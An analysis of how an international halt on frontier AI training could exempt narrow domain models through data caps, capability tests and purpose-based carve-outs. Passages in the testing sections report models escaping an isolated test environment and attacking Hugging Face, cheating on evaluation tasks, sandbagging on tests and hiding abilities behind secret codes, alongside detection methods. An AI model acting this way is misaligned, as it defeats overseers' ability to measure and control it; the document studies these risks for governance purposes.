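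The Straits Times reports that British ministers are considering whether to intervene when AI companies partner with institutions that hold large genome datasets. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data separately from that of biological AI tools.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling data may be especially effective now that compute and programming skill are easy to obtain. Restricting access works for rare laboratory measurements, but general-purpose training uses ordinary writing, which anyone can collect, so a halt would have to control what goes into each large training run instead.

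A protein exemption could also leave out data on dangerous viruses, as the biosecurity proposals suggest, to satisfy governments that worry more about pandemics than about superintelligence. Only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, are viral, so most protein developers would lose little data. A vaccine developer, however, would lose the data it needed most and would have to work under supervision.

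### A list, a share or a cap

The simplest exemption would be a closed list of permitted data. A run could exceed the general limit if it used only listed data, such as amino-acid sequences, weather measurements or recordings from car sensors. Inspectors would not have to weigh one kind of data against another, because even one folder of web pages would end the exemption. The Biosecurity Data Levels take the opposite approach and restrict only listed data. A halt could not safely do that, because a developer could evade it by training on a kind of general data that the drafters had forgotten to list.

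The list would have to describe where data came from as well as what it looked like, because a developer could encode English text in the letters biologists use to write protein sequences. A closed list would also exclude many harmless models, because domain work often needs a little ordinary language. A transcription model, for example, has to learn from written transcripts. The European Union's rule relies partly on the kind of output a model can generate, which is a cruder sign of whether the model is general-purpose.

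A treaty could instead cap general data at a share of the training run, such as 5% or 10%. This leaves room for labels and instructions, but the drafters have to specify how the share is measured. Suppose a company stores one page of text for every nineteen pages of protein data, so text makes up 5% of its files. If it trains on the text ten times and the proteins once, text makes up 34% of the data processed in training. The cap should therefore apply to the tokens processed in training, counting every repetition.

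The remaining option is an absolute cap on the compute used to train on general data. A company could train on as much protein data as it liked, but its training on general data could never exceed a fixed number of FLOP.

The difference between a share and a cap grows with the size of the run. None of the proposals contains the calculation that follows, which assumes that every token takes the same amount of compute. If a share *s* of a run of *C* FLOP goes to general text, that text receives *s* × *C*. For the run in the example, and for one five times larger:

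5% of 2 × 10^24 = 10^23 FLOP

10% of 10^25 = 10^24 FLOP

The first result equals the most that the MIRI draft allows for post-training an existing model, and the second equals its strict threshold for a new model. Any exempt run larger than 10^25 could therefore satisfy a 10% rule and still contain a forbidden amount of general training.

| Size of exempt run (FLOP) | General training allowed at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
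|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^22 | 5 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 | 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

A company could exploit this by padding a general run with domain data. To fit 10^24 FLOP of text under a 10% limit, it would have to use another 9 × 10^24 FLOP on proteins or weather records, which need not be useful to it. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the padding would cost around nine million. That would deter most universities but not a leading AI company.

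These figures give only a rough idea of how capable the mixed model would be. A budget of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens of text. A company that wanted only a language model might get a better one from the same compute by training a smaller model on more text. The mixed model also has to use some of its parameters for proteins. But larger models tend to learn more from each token, so the text might improve the mixed model more than the FLOP count suggests.

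A cap avoids the padding problem because adding protein data doesn't increase the amount of text allowed. A natural level would be 10^22 FLOP, since the MIRI draft already lets anyone use that much for training without approval. The company in the example could then devote 0.5% of its run to general data, and a company with a run of 10^25 FLOP could devote 0.1%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the cap would still allow training on about 24 billion tokens of general data, which is plenty for labels and instructions.

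A cap would become less effective as algorithms improved, as would the main compute threshold. It would also have to apply to the total across successive training runs of the same model. Still, a cap combined with a list seems the best of these designs. Only data not on the list would count toward the cap. A model could then train on a limited amount of an unfamiliar kind of data without losing its exemption.

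### Code, mathematics, papers and captions

Under any design, the parties would have to define general data. The table below shows how each rule would treat the difficult cases if code, mathematics and scientific prose counted as general.

| Material | Closed list | Maximum share | Cap on general compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics and scientific papers | Forbids them | Allows large amounts in a large run | Allows a small, fixed amount |
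| Captions and transcripts | Forbids them unless the list makes an exception | May forbid them even in a small model | Usually allows them |
| Text written by a general model | Forbids it | Counts it as text but ignores the model that wrote it | The same, unless the writer's training also counts |
| Domain data produced by a domain model | Allows it if listed | Allows it | Allows it |
| A run that starts from a general model | Allows it if only new data counts | The same; padding can also hide the old training | Usually forbids it if all past training counts |

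Code could be classed as specialised data, since a company might want it for something as narrow as programming factory machines. But a model that writes software well could help to build better AI, which a halt is meant to prevent. Public code also contains a lot of ordinary language in its comments and documentation. If the drafters put code on the permitted list, an AI company could train a powerful programming model with no compute limit. Counting code as general data would hinder the factory project, though a small one might fit under the compute cap.

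Mathematics is harder to classify. Textbooks explain it in prose, while formal proofs use a strict symbolic language that a computer can check. A treaty could exempt training on formal proofs and count textbooks as general data, and inspectors would have little trouble telling them apart. But researchers don't yet know whether a model trained on a huge number of proofs would become better at reasoning in general once it was taught to use language. Until they do, a cautious treaty would not exempt formal proofs either.

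Scientific papers use ordinary language to discuss specialised subjects. Meta trained Galactica-120B, a language model for science released in 2022, mainly on text but also on protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concludes that the model probably avoided the executive order's lower threshold, because biological data did not make up most of its training. Under a halt, a specialised label would bring an exemption instead of a lower threshold, so a company could call a model like this scientific even though it can read and write English. A halt should therefore count papers as general data, whatever their subject.

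Captions and transcripts show how a share can be too strict as well as too lax. An hour of speech contains perhaps 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens of text. If a transcription model divides the sound into 25 tokens a second, the same hour yields 90,000 tokens of audio. Text then makes up about 12% of the total and breaks a 10% rule. But a model with two billion parameters that learned from a million hours of speech would spend only

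6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^10) = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

on the transcripts, about a seventieth of a 10^22 cap. A closed list could permit text that accompanies a recording or an image, but it would then need a limit on length, or a developer could attach a whole book to each photograph.

### Synthetic data and inherited weights

Synthetic data (data that a model produces) cannot all go into one category. The Protein Data Bank held about 213,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment, according to Epoch AI's survey. Two databases of AI-predicted structures held a combined 986 million entries, more than 4,000 times as many. A ban on synthetic data would therefore remove most of the structures available for training protein models, even though the models that predicted them cannot generate text.

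Synthetic text from a general model is much more worrying. A large language model could write millions of worked answers to questions about proteins, and a new model trained on them might learn a way of reasoning along with the biology. A share or a cap would count the new model's training on those answers but would leave out the compute used to train the general model, as happens with distillation under a compute limit. The parties could add the general model's training to the total, as Keep the Future Human proposes for compute limits. They could also exclude the output of general models from exempt runs, which would be easier to apply wherever developers kept records of where their data came from.

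*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends checking the provenance of training data (where it came from and who has changed it). The paper addresses biological misuse, but exempting domain work from a halt would need similar records. Without them, a protein sequence invented by a general model would look much like one measured in a laboratory.

A model can also start a run with general abilities, even if the run uses no general data. Epoch AI describes Llama-molinst-protein-7b, which researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7b, a general language model from Meta, on instructions about proteins. A company could go further and train such a model only on amino acid sequences. All of the new data would be on the permitted list, so no general compute would count against the cap, even though the model could already use language when the run began.

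The parties could close this gap by counting all the data that a model and its predecessors were trained on. Meta trained LLaMA-7b on about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. This would exceed a cap of 10^22 FLOP on general training before the protein training began. Limiting general training to 10% of the total would be less effective even with the full history included, because another 4 × 10^23 FLOP of protein training would bring the general share down to 9.5%.

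The MIRI draft's limit on post-training existing models already covers part of this problem, whatever data is used, but it also applies to existing protein models. The owners of xTrimoPGLM-100B could train it further with only a sixth of its original compute, even if they used nothing but new protein sequences. A data exemption could lift the limit for them while keeping it for general models, if they could document the model's whole history.

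Many companies publish a model's parameters without listing its training data, so a developer who builds on that model may not know what it learned from. A treaty could treat any earlier model with undocumented training data as general-purpose, which would push protein companies to keep good records or train from scratch. This rule would also cover some harmless models, because long training on proteins can erase much of what a language model knew. Records of its training data wouldn't show how much remained.

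## Drawing the line by what the model can do

Records of training data can't show how much ability a retrained model has kept from its earlier training, but testing the model might. A capability test permits or forbids a training run according to what the resulting model can do. A language model that could no longer use English after long training on proteins would count as a protein model under this test.

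A capability test comes closest to measuring what supporters of a halt fear. An accurate one would avoid both errors of a compute limit. It would let the protein company train a model of any size, since a larger protein model still can't do AI research. It would also catch the small student model distilled from gpt-oss-120B, which used too little compute to break the ban in the MIRI draft. The limit also wouldn't need lowering every year, because a model with a forbidden level of ability would still be forbidden if better algorithms let a developer train it with a tenth of the compute.

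Nobody has such an accurate test, and "capability" is ambiguous. Testers can measure how dangerous a model is at particular tasks, such as AI research or breaking into computers, or how general it is. The people enforcing a halt need a measure of danger to decide what to forbid, while a measure of generality would mainly help them decide what to exempt.

### What would trigger a halt?

*Coordinated Pausing* set out a basic procedure in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause some of its work. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too. They would all resume once they had analysed the capability, taken precautions and met agreed safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure would make anyone pause. The stronger versions rely on an agreement among developers, a shared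 auditor or a legal duty.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four options for pacing. The simplest is a temporary freeze, under which companies could not improve their best models, including those they keep for internal use. A freeze avoids having to define dangerous capability, because the limit is whatever the best models can already do. But AI Futures Project suggests enforcing it by making frontier companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would stop a protein team inside one of those companies from training, but not an independent protein company.

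The later options rely more on judging what models can do:

- Companies would reserve fixed shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The government would adjust the shares as tests showed how fast capabilities were growing. It could use a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.
- Companies could use only weaker models for their own AI research. The limit could be an index score, but AI Futures Project prefers a simpler rule that allows only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
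- Independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling, perhaps 1% a month. AI Futures Project considers this the best option if done well. It also warns that companies would lobby the assessors and that a government could abuse their judgements.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed a narrower trigger the same month. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or useful applications. IFP gives the protein model AlphaFold as an example of such an application, so this version of pacing might increase the compute available for protein models.

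IFP also cites the kind of evidence a threshold might use. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. One project with two human participants would be a weak basis for a treaty limit, but larger experiments could follow the same design.

A halt could also define its limit as a length of time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI treaty could similarly forbid any model from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach dangerous capability within, say, two years. This would cover models that are safe in themselves but would greatly speed up the development of a dangerous one. The protein model would pass, because it wouldn't save the team any time. This limit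 would be harder to verify than Iran's, because inspectors there could weigh the uranium, while testers would have to estimate how fast a hypothetical team could work using methods that nobody has discovered yet.

The MIRI draft also defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." This definition makes the treaty's purpose clear, but no inspector could safely test for that capability. Scher and colleagues therefore use compute limits for the main prohibition. Capability matters only in monitored runs, where worrying abilities in one model can lead officials to pause a whole class of runs.

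### Measuring how general a model is

Existing law offers little help with measuring generality. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that most legal definitions describe what a model produces, and that few capture the breadth of what it can do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a 2022 proposal to list the distinct tasks that AI systems can perform and call a system general-purpose if it can do more than a set number of them. The count would depend on how finely the list divided tasks and how well a system had to perform each one, since even a crude autocomplete program can write a bad report.

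*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. They cover ten abilities, which are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

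Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score and is divided into narrower tasks with their own weights. In hearing, for example, speech recognition is worth 4%, the quality of the model's voice 3%, and phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement 1% each. Evaluators decide how much credit to give a model for each task, then add up the results. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

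Hendrycks and colleagues don't score any domain models, but their weights allow a rough estimate.

| Model | Tested abilities it could show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | None | 0% (estimate) |
| Weather forecasting | None | 0% (estimate) |
| Image generation | Generating images | Up to 3% (estimate) |
| Speech transcription | Recognising speech | Up to 4% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 | Mostly knowledge and written language | 27% |
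| GPT-5 | Some of every ability except storing long-term memories | 57% |

The protein model scores zero because the battery uses words, pictures and sounds, and the model can process none of them. Any limit between about 5% and 25% would separate these domain models from GPT-4. A driving model is harder to place. It would earn some credit for vision, but most of what it does would not count because the battery leaves out motor skills.

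A simple total can hide serious weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model could score 90% and still be unable to store a new memory, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares totals that penalise weak areas to different degrees. A generalised mean does this. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, each as a fraction of its maximum, the total is

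*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities pull the total down further. With *p* at 0.5, GPT-5's score drops from 57% to 49%, GPT-4's from 27% to 15%, and the transcription model's from 4% to 0.4%. GPT-4's score is then nearly 40 times the transcription model's, up from about 7 times, although the gap in percentage points is smaller. But as *p* approaches zero, a single score of zero brings the total to zero. GPT-5 can't store long-term memories, so its total would fall to zero, level with the protein model's.

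*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about such batteries. Nobody has established that a question designed for people measures the same property in a machine, or that scores are comparable across different kinds of model. Psychologists validated the theory on humans, which doesn't settle either point.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by first measuring what each question demands. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A puzzle about somebody's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o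 rated 16,108 questions this way, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers leave out every question that makes a higher demand on some other scale. They group the remaining questions by difficulty and fit an S-shaped curve to the share that the model answers correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))).

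Here *d* is the level of demand, *k* controls how steeply the curve falls, and *a* is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

This ability score would be harder to manipulate than an average score. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would push its average below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3. Negotiators could therefore add harder questions later without changing the meaning of an old limit.

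ADeLe works only with text, so it couldn't test the protein and transcription models. A treaty would have to score them as zero or find new scales. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using ADeLe to apply the European Union's legal definition of a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality". The proposal would combine scores for attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning into one number.

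A low score for generality doesn't make a model safe. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that can engineer a pandemic, wage cyberwar or do AI research without human help as separate categories, and note that some strategically important types of AI could arrive before AGI. A model built only for AI research might know nothing about music or history and still be what a halt should stop. A developer seeking an exemption should therefore also have to show through tests that its model lacks specific abilities, above all the ability to do AI research.

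### Testing before training ends

A test at the end of training may come too late, because thieves could steal a model that failed it, or the developer could use the model anyway. Testing can also do harm. IFP says that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that this happened during a test of the models' hacking skills.

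People may also take too long to agree on what a test has found. AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing no later than roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. It warns that by the time most people agree that companies have reached this point, they may have passed more dangerous ones.

Supporters of capability tests can reply that testers needn't wait for the finished model. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout a run, and the MIRI draft lets officials ask for them. Testers could examine a checkpoint after every twentieth of the planned compute and stop the run when one reached a trigger level. To be safe, the trigger would have to satisfy

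trigger ≤ dangerous level − largest gain between tests − largest error in the test.

Testing more often limits how much a model can improve between tests, but doesn't reduce the error in the tests themselves. The tests also have to be quick. If training continued during a week-long test, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 24 times the compute that the MIRI draft allows for an entire model. The alternative is to leave the chips idle during the test, which companies would resist.

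A pre-training checkpoint may also look much weaker than the model will be after post-training. Testers would need to do some post-training on each checkpoint themselves, and the developer might still know better methods. This matters much less for a protein model, because testers only have to confirm that it isn't learning to write, program or do AI research, not find the limits of what it can do with proteins. If its training data contains only proteins, testing a few checkpoints should be enough.

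Good forecasts would make it easier to decide before a run starts. Broad trends in capability are fairly predictable, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that AI systems' capabilities correlate highly with pre-training compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes a way to combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compare it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. A treaty could use the same method to freeze capabilities at the level of a named model.

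Specific abilities are harder to forecast. *Coordinated Pausing* starts from the observation that dangerous abilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably. Zhou and colleagues can predict quite well whether a model will answer a new question correctly, even one of an unfamiliar type, but only after the model has taken their battery of tests. They also found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improves in models that work through problems step by step. A forecast based on planned size would therefore miss part of the improvement in reasoning.

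Researchers also sometimes disagree about whether capability growth has already sped up. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models are on a new, higher trend of capability growth, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR published a time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

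A model can cheat on such a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If evaluators count this as a failure, they may underestimate a model that could also have done the task without cheating, but if they count it as a success, they may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have. METR doesn't regard its June figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

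A treaty with a 40-hour limit would permit GPT-5.6 Sol under one scoring rule and forbid it under the others. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a test could underestimate a model by that much, the trigger would have to be at most a twenty-fourth of the dangerous level, even before allowing for progress between tests. A factor of 24 is about 4.6 doublings. IFP puts the doubling time for software tasks at roughly seven months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May that it was closer to four. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change a model's measured ability by the equivalent of 18 to 32 months of progress.

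The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. A model takes the test through a harness, a program that presents the task, passes on the model's moves and manages the information it has to work with. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any company, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

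The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is sensible for comparing companies. But a halt has to account for the most a model can do, and the model's owner could switch to the better harness as soon as the inspectors left. A treaty should therefore use the highest score that any known harness achieves. The drawback is that a model could then exceed the limit without further training if somebody wrote better software for it.

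These disputes hardly affect domain work. The protein model would score zero under any of METR's scoring rules and with either harness. The choice of testing rule matters most for general models near the limit, so it makes a freeze hard to enforce but does little to weaken an exemption for narrow models.

### Models that do worse than they could

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a halt, a developer close to the limit would want a low score. It could get one by giving the model vague instructions, no tools or too little time. Even honest testers can miss an ability because they don't know the right method for bringing it out, and this has happened often enough that a low score should count as weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

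The obvious remedy is to have independent testers, rather than the developer, do the elicitation. They could be allowed to fine-tune the model and choose their own harness, and be guaranteed a minimum amount of compute for each test. They could also retest approved models as elicitation methods improved. But discovering a capability after approval would help little if the developer had already released the model for anyone to download, so the original limit would still need a safety margin.

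A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. AI Futures Project worries that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research (sandbagging). It thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks. If a little training produced a sudden jump in performance, the model probably had the ability already. Automated auditors could also review the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to sandbag.

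Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested by drawing tasks from real work and keeping them secret. Fine-tuning seems the more reliable defence, since it doesn't depend on fooling the model. Neither method is conclusive, particularly for a model that understands its situation better than its testers do.

A real protein model can't recognise a test or decide to fail it. The danger for an exemption is a general model disguised as a protein model, perhaps one that uses English only when the text arrives in a secret code. Testers could check for this by briefly training the model and an untrained copy of the same design on ordinary text. A real protein model should learn to write at most slightly faster than the untrained copy. A model that wrote good paragraphs within an hour would be a language model.

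## Drawing the line by declared purpose

Some models that people would want during a halt fail every test described so far. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model that reads patients' records and suggests diagnoses. The run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, the records are ordinary prose, and a model that can reason about them will probably do fairly well on tests of general ability. A purpose test could still let the hospitals go ahead because the model is for medicine.

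### Why purpose might have to count

A halt only works if governments join it and stay in. A government with a large drug industry would struggle to explain to patients why it had outlawed part of the search for new medicines. Scher and colleagues seem to recognise this, and they expect access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses to attract hesitant states. Under their draft, only members may own large numbers of AI chips or do AI work that needs supervision. Access would do little to attract states unless the allowed uses include something they want.

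Purpose is also the only one of the four tests that takes benefits into account. Benefits matter because many people would accept a small risk for a cancer drug but not for an advertisement. A FLOP count doesn't distinguish a model that finds cancer drugs from an equally large one that writes advertisements. Data and capability tests estimate how general or dangerous a model might be, but not how much good it would do.

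Drafters also can't foresee every worthwhile use. Officials with the power to license training can judge each case as it comes, review the developer's security and past conduct, and attach conditions.

The political argument is probably the strongest of these, but it supports any kind of exemption, not just one based on purpose. A treaty that exempted protein data would also please the drug industry, without requiring anyone to judge intentions. A purpose test becomes hard to avoid only for models like the hospitals', which combine specialised work with ordinary language.

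### The exemption clauses in the MIRI draft

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit runs above the strict threshold under the body's oversight, and can create a presumption that the body will approve runs between the two thresholds.

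The clause has no upper limit on compute, no expiry date and no definition of "safe". It also leaves open whether an exemption covers one project or a whole activity. If the technical body responded to the first application by exempting medical technology as a class, everyone who could describe a model as medical would be exempt too.

The Director-General makes the initial judgement, but the United States and China have the final say. They appoint the Director-General together through the Executive Council, and either can veto a carve-out.

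*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distributes this power more widely. This closely related text, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council to approve a carve-out. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats and elected states hold ten, so the elected members could approve a carve-out even if all five permanent members opposed it. That would protect applicants from a single hostile government, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to this voting rule.

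Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers research rather than the size of training runs. Its first paragraph leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels" (artificial superintelligence). The second paragraph permits and encourages application-specific work but omits "toward ASI levels", so the work must not advance general capabilities at all. If a drug company found a training method that also made language models slightly better, the first paragraph would probably leave its research unrestricted, but the permission in the second would not cover it.

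The applications listed in the first paragraph include "scientific discovery". AI research is a science, and a model that could make discoveries in it unaided is close to what the halt is supposed to prevent. Only the condition about general capabilities excludes such a model from the exemption, so the article relies on a capability test even though it is worded in terms of purpose.

The article on research in the If Anyone Builds It draft has no exemption for applications. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient. A protein laboratory that improved the transformer for its own work could therefore be doing restricted research even if it had no interest in general AI.

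Article VIII names drug discovery as permitted research but doesn't raise the compute limit, so a large drug-discovery model still needs a carve-out under Article IV. Even with a carve-out, the developer must still use training techniques from the approved list.

Article II(2)(a) presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. Developers who skip the application have no opportunity to prove otherwise, so a medical purpose counts only if officials accept it beforehand. This prevents a company caught halfway through a forbidden run from defending it as medical work.

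The If Anyone Builds It draft contains the same presumption, and also lets members take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but they can include cyber operations and military attacks on AI hardware. Under the presumption, an unlicensed drug model could legally count as a project that justifies them.

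### Following one application

A drug company might want to train a model with 100 billion parameters to predict how candidate molecules bind to proteins and which molecules are likely to harm patients. Training would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the strict threshold. The MIRI draft does not describe an application form, but its clauses imply the following steps.

| Step | What the company provides | Who can stop the run | What officials examine |
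|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-out | A statement of purpose | Director-General, United States, China | Purpose, and a forecast of safety |
| Report | An estimate of total FLOP | Technical body | Compute |
| Data review | Supervised access to all training data | Technical body | Data |
| Code review | The training code | US and Chinese inspectors | Training methods |
| Written approval | Access to the training facility | US and Chinese inspectors | No stated criteria |
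| Monitoring | Checkpoints and notice of changes | Technical body | Capability, and whether the run matches the plan |

The company's government would report the run, because the draft places that duty on states. Staff of the technical body could then examine the data at the training facility or through a secure connection, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. The size of the run would give them an obvious question to ask. It needs about

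(5 × 10^24) / (6 × 10^11) = 8.3 × 10^12 tokens,

while the main public protein databases contain roughly 1.4 trillion amino acids, on the estimate used earlier. The company would have to go through that data about six times or add something else, such as genomes, simulated molecules or scientific papers. If it added large numbers of papers, the model would learn language along with chemistry, and the case for treating it as a drug model would become much weaker.

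The US and Chinese inspectors would then check the code, and either side could demand changes or refuse approval. This would give each government a second chance to stop a project it had already declined to veto.

With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, training would take about 146 days. A dishonest company might begin by training on protein data and switch to web pages in the third month. To guard against this, the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, and the company must report each change as it happens. Tests on checkpoints could also reveal the switch.

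The technical body can pause a whole class of runs, so an honest drug company might lose months because somebody else's biological model alarmed the testers. The work could also stop if states distrust the monitoring. *The Closing Window* notes that, as a last resort, states might switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off.

The declared purpose matters only for the carve-out, which lets a company enter a process that would otherwise reject the run for its size. Officials then rely mainly on data, methods and capability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise suggests logging and reviewing training data to check that it complies with research restrictions. For direct evidence of intent, inspectors would need something closer to the scheme in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*,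 which would let US and Chinese inspectors read a company's internal messages and work logs.

The hospitals would have a harder time getting approval. Their data is language, and their checkpoints would probably show some general ability, so both technical reviews would count against them. Officials could approve the run only if they decided that its medical value outweighed those warnings.

### Scientific preserves under a hardwired pause

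The hardwired pause of October 2026 would end production of training-capable chips, so exemptions would depend on hardware. Holliday explains in Nautilus that the new inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. A drug company that bought them could run an approved model but could not practically train one that size, whatever purpose it declared.

As an exception, Mint tentatively proposes "scientific preserves" where declared research could still use such chips, if there is "adequate cooperation". Like a carve-out, a preserve starts with a declaration of purpose. But it also has a limited stock of chips, which caps the total training that mislabelled projects could do there.

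The size of that stock limits what a preserve could train. With 1,000 chips as fast as the H100, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation, or 2.5 times the compute needed for the drug model above. It could also train a general model far above MIRI's strict threshold. Matching GPT-6 Astra would be much harder. Fithian estimates that training it took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would mean at least 33 to 50 years on 1,000 chips of the same speed.

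That margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. If their efficiency tripled every year, 1,000 chips would be as useful after a little over four years as 100,000 are at the start, well before a ten-year pause ended. A preserve would therefore need to restrict research or regularly cut the number of chips, as well as check what people used the chips for.

For some time, there would also be training-capable chips outside the preserves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace older chips. During those years, a drug company might still use old chips outside the preserves, if the monitors allowed it.

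A preserve has one useful feature that the MIRI draft's carve-outs lack, a gate that the finished model must pass through to leave. Holliday says that inference-only chips could accept only approved models, and Mint describes chips with one model's parameters built into the hardware. A drug model could leave the preserve on such a chip for use in laboratories, and nobody could use the chip to retrain it. Security would still depend on keeping copies of the parameters away from ordinary chips.

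### Plans that leave narrow AI alone by default

The MIRI draft needs carve-outs largely because its compute limit is so low. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti's *A Narrow Path* set their upper limits at 10^27 FLOP, which is 200 times the drug model's compute. The model would also fall below their lower thresholds of 10^25 FLOP.

The two plans differ more in their rules on computing speed. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. A cluster just below that threshold would need about four years to train the drug model, so in practice the company would have to use a licensed facility. Aguirre would require reports only above 10^18 FLOP per second. A thousand H100s, just under that threshold, could finish the run in five months.

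Aguirre's lighter rules for narrow systems also mean a developer of Tool AI would not need to ask for a medical exemption. The hospitals' model would be harder to classify, but its low autonomy might count in its favour, since it would only suggest diagnoses to a doctor.

This approach avoids many disputes over purpose, but it permits training that MIRI considers too risky. Proponents of a 10^24 limit have to decide what to do about large domain models, a question that can mostly be postponed if the limit is 10^27.

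Anthropic's pause is an example of a company defining its own exemption. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research would continue and make up for some of the delay. That exception is reasonable in a voluntary pause, but in a treaty, rivals would want to know what counted as "smaller-scale" and whether the research improved the flagship.

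### New labels and new uses

Developers could get around a purpose test by changing a model's label. A company that wanted a general research assistant could call it a drug-discovery model, train it on chemistry papers and truthfully say that chemists would use it. The model would still be able to read, reason and write, and another team could use it for AI research.

The data review would catch crude cases, such as a supposed protein model trained on web pages. But the hospitals need ordinary language in their data, so its presence proves nothing about their motives. Purpose tests are most useful for this kind of model, where false declarations are also hardest to detect.

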